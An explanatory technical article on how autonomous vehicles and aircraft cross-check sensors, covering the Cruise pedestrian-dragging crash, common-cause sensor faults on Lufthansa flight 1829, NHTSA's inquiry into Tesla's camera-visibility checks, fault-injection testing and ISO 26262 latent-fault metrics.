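A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule for where to stop, but the map misplaced that lane's edge. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them.

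*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the taxi had sent a request for guidance to its remote assistance centre but moved off without waiting for an answer. In his longer analysis of the crash, Koopman notes that the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian.

### Which wheel, and how the taxi stopped

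The taxi could have continued for up to 30 m (100 feet) in search of a place to stop, but it stopped after 6 m because its wheels were turning at different speeds. According to Quinn Emanuel's explanation, reported in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), a diagnostic indicated "a failed wheel speed sensor" because the left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg.

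Exponent found no evidence that any sensor's hardware had failed. It traced the stop to an accumulated difference between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the other three. Koopman, citing Exponent's graph of wheel speeds, instead describes the left front wheel as spinning at perhaps 9 m/s (20 mph) when traction control acted.

The accounts may describe different moments. The taxi was a modified Chevrolet Bolt, which has front-wheel drive, as readers of The Autopian pointed out, so its motor could spin a front wheel but not a rear one. A camera image from 3.4 seconds after the impact shows the woman's leg around the left rear wheel. Perhaps the left front wheel spun first, and her leg then kept the left rear wheel from turning as fast as the others. Exponent did not specify whether the rear wheel was turning too fast or too slowly, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

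There is also some disagreement about how the taxi stopped. Cruise's software had five degraded states, ranked by how much of the car's ability to drive remained:

| State | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | finishes its shift |
| 2 | completes its trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | slows gradually to a stop while steering away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
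| 5 | stops quickly in its lane |

Exponent writes that the degraded state caused an "immediate stop". Koopman argues that the stop was gradual, which fits the timeline better. The taxi took three seconds to stop from at most 3.4 m/s, so its average deceleration was no more than about 1.1 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s², it would have stopped in less than 0.6 seconds.

Cruise's chief operating officer gave another version in a message the next morning, writing that the taxi was looking for somewhere to pull over "before e-stop hit". Luu reproduces the message in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The phrase could be loose wording for the automatic stop, or an early mistake about what had happened. Exponent's analysis of the recorded data is stronger evidence than a message written within hours of the crash.

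### A wrong diagnosis that led to a useful stop

The wheel readings did disagree, but the diagnostic misidentified the cause. The response happened to limit the harm. A milder response to the same diagnosis would probably have hurt the woman more, because the first three of Cruise's degraded states would have let the taxi continue pulling over.

Discarding the wheel reading that differed from the other three could have had the same effect. The software would still have had an accurate speed, but no sign that the taxi was dragging someone.

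A sensor failure was also unlikely given the base rate. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours has about a one in 60 million chance of failing in any given six seconds. The chance is higher just after a collision, which can damage a sensor. But the taxi had just run over something, so an obstructed wheel was a much more obvious possibility. The anti-lock brakes and traction control had both acted in the previous six seconds, which suggested a problem between the tyres and the road.

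Software could allow for this by treating a large difference between the wheels' sensor readings after a collision as possible contact with a person. The car would then stop and stay where it was until someone had checked, which is also a reasonable response to a broken sensor. Koopman argues for a stricter rule, under which the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

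Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and describes an update to the collision-detection software that would have kept the taxi stationary after its first stop. The report does not mention the wheel-speed diagnostic. Cruise estimated that the original problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 100 to 1,000 days.

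California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it by the morning after the crash, but that the staff who briefed regulators did not point it out. They played or tried to play a full video, but connection problems disrupted it in several meetings. The investigators found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators, but they did not interview the regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

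### What needless braking costs

If a car braked hard at every suspected fault, false alarms would cause crashes. A separate US investigation of Cruise gives some idea of the risk, although it did not concern sensor-fault alarms. NHTSA opened that investigation (PE22014) in December 2022 after reports of three rear-end crashes that injured two people, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) explains that the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The software might wrongly predict that road user's path, lose precision because the road user was so close, or react to a supposed danger ahead. All three original crashes happened with a human safety driver in the car.

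NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, lists 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA judged that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related to the problem. The company recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US vehicles but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

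NHTSA's figures work out to about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. If hard braking after a false sensor alarm carried the same risk, the fleet with ten false alarms a day would have a crash about every 76 days. This estimate is rough because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the risk from needless braking could be higher or lower.

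A gentler response gives following drivers much more time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the cars still collide at a relative speed of 9 m/s. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at a little over 2.3 m/s².

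NHTSA also examined cases in which Cruise vehicles had become immobilised. None of these cases led to a crash or injury, but the agency noted that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stopped and how easily others could see it.

Making software slower to brake can also make a collision worse. The taxi in San Francisco took about half a second to command hard braking after the woman entered its lane. Koopman uses this delay to illustrate the trade-off between avoiding needless braking and responding quickly to a real obstacle. He argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm from the first impact.

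## When a faulty sensor passes the check

When the check misses a fault, the car's measured speed matches the outside evidence, so the car keeps using the wrong speed. Unlike a false alarm, this leaves no record for someone to investigate. Some errors are missed because they are too small to exceed the threshold. The more dangerous ones also affect the reference, so the sensor and the reference still agree.

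### Errors too small or too slow for the threshold

A fault below the 3.0 m/s threshold used earlier can still raise an alarm, because random errors sometimes push the residual above the threshold. The table assumes a car travelling at 25 m/s, ten independent comparisons a second and the same typical errors as before. The last column shows how hard the car must brake to stop within its planned distance, which assumed braking at 6 m/s².

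| Wheel reading too low by | Average time until an alarm | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 15 hours | 6.2 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 15 minutes | 6.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 36 seconds | 6.8 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s | 3 seconds | 7.1 m/s² |

The errors that stay hidden for hours are therefore ones the car can usually make up for by braking slightly harder, if the road has enough grip. A slow drift doesn't grow much larger before the check catches it. If the wheel reading falls by 0.1 m/s a week and the car drives ten hours a week, an alarm is very likely within six weeks, when the error is only about 0.6 m/s. Cumulative sums would detect the drift sooner.

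This protection depends on a reference that stays put while the sensor drifts.

### A reference with the same error

Suppose the wheels report $g$ times the true speed $v$, so $g$ is 1 for a sound system and 0.8 in the running example. The software sets the camera's distance scale by comparing it with the wheels at a time when the factor was $g_0$. An otherwise perfect camera then reports $g_0 v$, and the residual is

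$$r = (g - g_0)\,v$$

The check can detect only changes since the calibration. If a control unit has had the wrong tooth count since the car left the factory, $g$ and $g_0$ are both 0.8, and the residual is zero at every speed.

Adding a radar doesn't help if the software calibrates it in the same way, because all three estimates then agree on 20 m/s. A repair can make matters worse. If a workshop corrects the tooth count, the wheel estimate becomes 25 m/s while the camera and radar estimates stay at 20, so the software flags the wheel estimate as faulty even though it is the only correct one.

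The check therefore needs at least one reference with an independent scale, such as satellite Doppler speed or the mapped distance between two landmarks.

### Recalibration that follows a fault

Tyres wear, so the software can reasonably keep updating the tyre radius it uses. But the update can also hide a fault. Suppose dirt building up between the toothed ring and the sensor makes the sensor miss another 0.1% of its pulses with every hour of driving. Once an hour, the software compares the wheel speed with a satellite speed and adjusts the radius to remove half the difference. The difference never grows beyond about 0.2%, or 0.05 m/s at 25 m/s.

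After 200 hours, the sensor is missing a fifth of its pulses. The corrected speed is still almost right, but the stored radius has grown from 0.32 m to 0.40 m. If the dirt then falls off in a tunnel, where no satellite speed is available, the sensor counts every tooth again and the car measures its speed as 31 m/s when it is actually 25 m/s.

Adjusting the reference camera to match the wheel sensor is worse. The camera's scale then falls along with the failing sensor's readings, and after 200 hours both give 20 m/s.

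A limit on the learned radius prevents most of this. In the earlier example, wear reduces the radius by about 8 mm over the tyre's life, and a new tyre brings it back to 0.32 m. If the software caps the learned radius at 0.325 m, the lost pulses push it to that limit after about 15 hours, and the check can then report them. The limit is less useful when electrical noise adds pulses, because the fault could pass for wear until the reading is about 2.6% too high.

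Comparing the four wheels can also help reveal a fault, since their tyres usually wear at similar rates. If one wheel's apparent radius keeps changing while the others hold steady, it may have a bad sensor, a slow puncture or a replacement tyre, all of which deserve an inspection.

### How common causes cancel the benefit of a spare

If a sensor is wrong on a share $p$ of trips, and a fraction $\beta$ of those faults affects a second sensor too, the chance that both are wrong on the same trip is

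$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$$

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers coincidences. Engineers call $\beta$ the beta factor. The table uses the earlier illustrative figure of one faulty trip in a thousand.

| Share of faults common to both | Both wrong | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| none | once in 1,000,000 trips | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | once in 500,000 | 500 times |
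| 1% | once in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | once in 9,900 | 9.9 times |
| 50% | once in 2,000 | 2 times |

Once shared causes dominate, the improvement is roughly a factor of $1/\beta$, however reliable each sensor is. With $\beta$ at 10%, adding a third sensor exposed to the same causes reduces the chance that every sensor is wrong by less than 1%. Moving one of the original two to a separate power supply would reduce that chance far more if it halved the shared faults.

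Data sheets don't give $\beta$, and it is hard to estimate from tests. One joint failure in 20 gives a very uncertain estimate, and finding none doesn't rule out a value of a few per cent. ISO 26262 requires designers who rely on independence to look for shared causes, such as a common clock, connector, program or source of heat, but they can miss a cause that nobody has thought of.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

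On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. It had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose when the angle passes a limit. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describes how two of the sensors got stuck and the flight computers rejected the third, which was working.

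The first sensor's value stopped changing about eight minutes after take-off, and the second sensor's value stopped about a minute later. The aircraft's manufacturer put the frozen angle at about 4.5°, which was plausible at the time and caused no trouble. But the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and by 08:03 it had fallen to 4.2°.

The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disengaged the autopilot. The computers, which now calculated that the angle was 0.3° over the limit, pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute (20 m/s). After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft levelled off roughly 4,000 feet (1,200 m) lower, and the captain had to keep pulling to hold it there.

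The computers did have a cross-check. They compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far away. If two sensors are stuck at $f$ and the third correctly reads $x$, the average is $(2f+x)/3$. The sound sensor then differs from the average by

$$\frac{2}{3}\,|x-f|$$

and each stuck sensor by only half as much. As the real angle moves away from the stuck value, the sound sensor always reaches the threshold first. The computers rejected it 62 seconds after the autopilot went off.

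But that rejection did not cause the descent. While the first two sensors passed the check, the computers used only those two in their calculations. They used the third just for comparison, so its correct reading had no influence on the controls even before it was outvoted.

The check's mistaken result then slowed the diagnosis. A fault message identified sensor 3, and maintenance staff on the ground suggested turning off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this at 08:36, and nothing changed. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11, but the staff did not write that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen until 08:52. Seven minutes later the crew switched off unit 2. Too few accepted units were left, so the computers turned off the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed safely about 50 minutes later.

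Checking whether each reading was still changing could have helped. The angle of the nose varied by 8° during the descent, while two of the three sensors kept showing the same angle as before. A car can apply the same test to its wheel sensors whenever its speed clearly changes.

The manufacturer concluded that both sensors had frozen at an outside temperature of −35°C. An examination found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain it. A shared cause is still by far the best explanation, because if each sensor stuck independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the second sticking within a minute of the first would be about one in six million.

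The cause of the sensor failure was clearer in an earlier accident. An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people on board, after its first two angle-of-attack sensors had also stopped moving. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, then froze in flight.

Within five weeks of the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the problem recurred. Europe's aviation regulator made the procedure compulsory the next day. Switching off two units disables the protection that pushes the nose down, so no one has to identify the frozen sensors. A car applies the same principle if it stops responding to a disputed reading while it can still drive safely on other evidence.

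### Tesla's check on its own cameras

A car whose only outward-looking sensors are cameras can't check them against another type of sensor, so its software has to judge from the images whether the cameras still work well enough. Tesla has taken this approach since it began dropping radar in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. If glare or fog blinds the cameras, the software should detect this and warn the driver.

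In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects and responds properly to reduced visibility (PE24031). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

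A late warning is of little use to a driver who has been relying on the software. At 25 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 m before starting to brake, then needs another 52 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The warning therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that speed. The driver may also not know what is wrong, since a person can often still see the road through glare that has whitened a camera image.

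The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency said that the available data raised concerns about the updated system as well as the original one, and that it did not yet know which cars had the update. It planned to examine six more incidents. It also suspected that Tesla had under-reported crashes for part of the period, because the company could not consistently identify them all with its data and labelling.

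NHTSA's next letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), contains 24 requests. One concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. In another, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the software missed more real cases as a result. Setting a threshold usually involves this trade-off. The agency also requests the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts from two versions of the detection software, which would show where Tesla set its threshold.

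Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on crashes and false detections. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). In early December 2026, the case appeared to be still open, with no recall.

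### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software can't determine which sensor is right when their readings conflict with the cameras'. He said Tesla had switched off its radars to improve safety. Tesla and its supporters also point out that people drive mainly by sight, and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car.

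The argument about disagreement has some merit. A second sensor adds its own errors. For example, if a radar misclassifies an overhead sign as an obstacle, the car may brake needlessly. The Cruise investigation showed that needless braking has caused crashes. A company that uses only one kind of sensor can also put all its engineering effort into it.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Software that works from the sensor's raw light measurements could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. In tunnel tests by Gamache and colleagues, cycling through different exposures cut the error sharply, which supports the general idea that much of the problem lies in how a camera handles bright light. But no processing can recover detail where every pixel has reached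 its maximum, or light that fog scattered before it reached the lens.

In July 2026, the US safety agency closed a four-year-old inquiry into sudden slowing in Tesla vehicles because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This weakens the claim that Tesla's cars brake dangerously without cause, but it does not show whether radar would have made the slowing more or less common.

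However, the nine crashes happened in the conditions where radar is most useful. Fog, dust and low sun barely affect radar, and it would often have detected a vehicle that the cameras had lost. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras alone. The letter gives only the document's title, which could describe anything from a general finding to one engineer's opinion.

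Musk's question about which sensor to trust when they disagree is also easier to answer here than in a car without a driver. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera does not, the software could warn the driver without deciding which is right. Removing the radar would end the disagreement, but the camera may still miss the vehicle.

The public evidence can't show how often camera-only cars crash in poor visibility compared with cars that also have radar. Nine crashes have been counted among 3.2 million vehicles, but Tesla may have missed some, and a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for detection distances in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, which would allow a better comparison. For now, the evidence against Tesla's check on its cameras is considerably stronger than the evidence against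 relying on cameras alone.

### Injecting faults into a whole driving system

To find faults that the check misses, researchers can corrupt a sensor's data on purpose while the complete software drives a simulated car, then record whether anything detects the fault and what the car does. Waiting for crashes to reveal these faults is slow and costly.

AVFI, a tool from 2018, did this in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. It could alter camera or lidar data, the neural networks that interpret that data, and other hardware or software components. The number of possible faults is enormous, though, and most have no effect on the car, such as a camera image that freezes for a tenth of a second on an empty road.

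DriveFI, published in 2019, used a probabilistic model of the driving software to predict the effect of a fault before injecting it, and searched for the moments when a small error would do the most harm. In under four hours it found 561 faults that endangered the simulated car, while several weeks of random injection had found none. Both tools tested software that is now old, so the 561 faults are mainly of historical interest, but random testing can still miss rare dangerous faults. If one injected fault in 100,000 is dangerous, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

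More recent work concentrates on the sensors. Tian and colleagues' program, FADE, tests Baidu's Apollo with faults from internal damage and from outside effects such as weather. It uses fuzzing, repeatedly changing a fault's settings and building on the changes that make the driving worse. Matos and colleagues combine CARLA with Autoware, an open-source driving program, and inject noise and silent failures into lidar, satellite and inertial data. In a silent failure, the sensor keeps sending data without any error message, so the fault can be detected only from the data itself.

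These experiments mostly measure the harm that faults cause, but testing a cross-check also requires measuring the share of faults it detects. Suppose one check detects 900 of 1,000 injected faults, and the 100 it misses cause 30 crashes. Another detects only 800, but the 200 it misses are mostly trivial and cause five crashes. The second check is better, even though it detects fewer faults.

Faults that share a cause get the least attention. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that earlier work considers compound faults only marginally. FADE is an exception, since it can inject several faults caused by the same environmental condition. The equivalent for a speed check would be to make the wheel, camera and radar speeds all read 20% low at once and see whether anything in the car detects the error. Tests that break one sensor at a time miss this case, so a check may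 get excellent results in them and still have the same weakness as the one on flight 1829.

### Testing the checker

The check itself can stop working. If its program crashes, its threshold is corrupted or it runs on old data, it may raise no alarms, just as it would if the sensors were healthy.

A deliberate offset can show whether the check still responds:

1. Copy the latest wheel speeds to a separate part of memory, so that the brakes never receive the altered values.
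2. Subtract 5 m/s from each copied speed and run the normal comparison on them.
3. Confirm that the alarm comes within two comparisons and that the software identifies the wheels as the faulty source.
4. Repeat with 5 m/s added, and with an offset of 0.5 m/s for the cumulative sums, which should take about four seconds.
5. Run the unaltered speeds and confirm that there is no alarm.

The altered data must pass through the same program and processor as the real data, or the test shows only that a second copy of the check works. Even a perfect result doesn't rule out errors that the sensors share. If the wheel and camera speeds are both 20% too low, subtracting 5 m/s from the wheel speed still creates a residual of −5 m/s, and the test passes.

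A start-up test can check the wiring, memory, clocks and power supplies before the car moves. The speed scale can be tested only after the car has accelerated. Until that test is done, the car can keep its speed down and leave more room.

The benefit of these tests depends more on which failures they can detect than on how often they run. Suppose the checker fails silently once in 100,000 hours and a car drives for 10,000 hours in its life. Without any test, the checker is not working for about 5% of that time on average, so about one sensor fault in 20 goes unchecked. A perfect test before every one-hour trip reduces this to one in 200,000. If the test misses 10% of the ways in which the checker can fail, about one sensor fault in 200 still goes unchecked, and running the test more often hardly helps.

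ISO 26262 calls a hidden failure of this kind a latent fault. It does no harm alone, but it becomes dangerous in combination with a second fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set time. For electronic hardware, the standard measures how well a design avoids such faults:

$$\text{latent-fault metric} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{latent}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}} - \lambda_{\text{single}}}$$

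Here $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware, $\lambda_{\text{single}}$ is the rate of faults that can cause danger on their own, and $\lambda_{\text{latent}}$ is the rate of faults that stay hidden. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its targets are 60% for grade B, 80% for C and 90% for D. If the denominator is 100 failures per billion hours and eight of those stay hidden, the metric is 92%, which meets the target for D.

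The metric counts only random hardware failures, so it excludes errors such as a wrong tooth count or a camera scale taken from the wheels, however long they stay hidden. The standard normally treats combinations of three or more independent faults as safe unless there is a reason in the design to consider them. A manufacturer therefore needs a test of the checker, but usually doesn't need a second test to confirm that the first one works.
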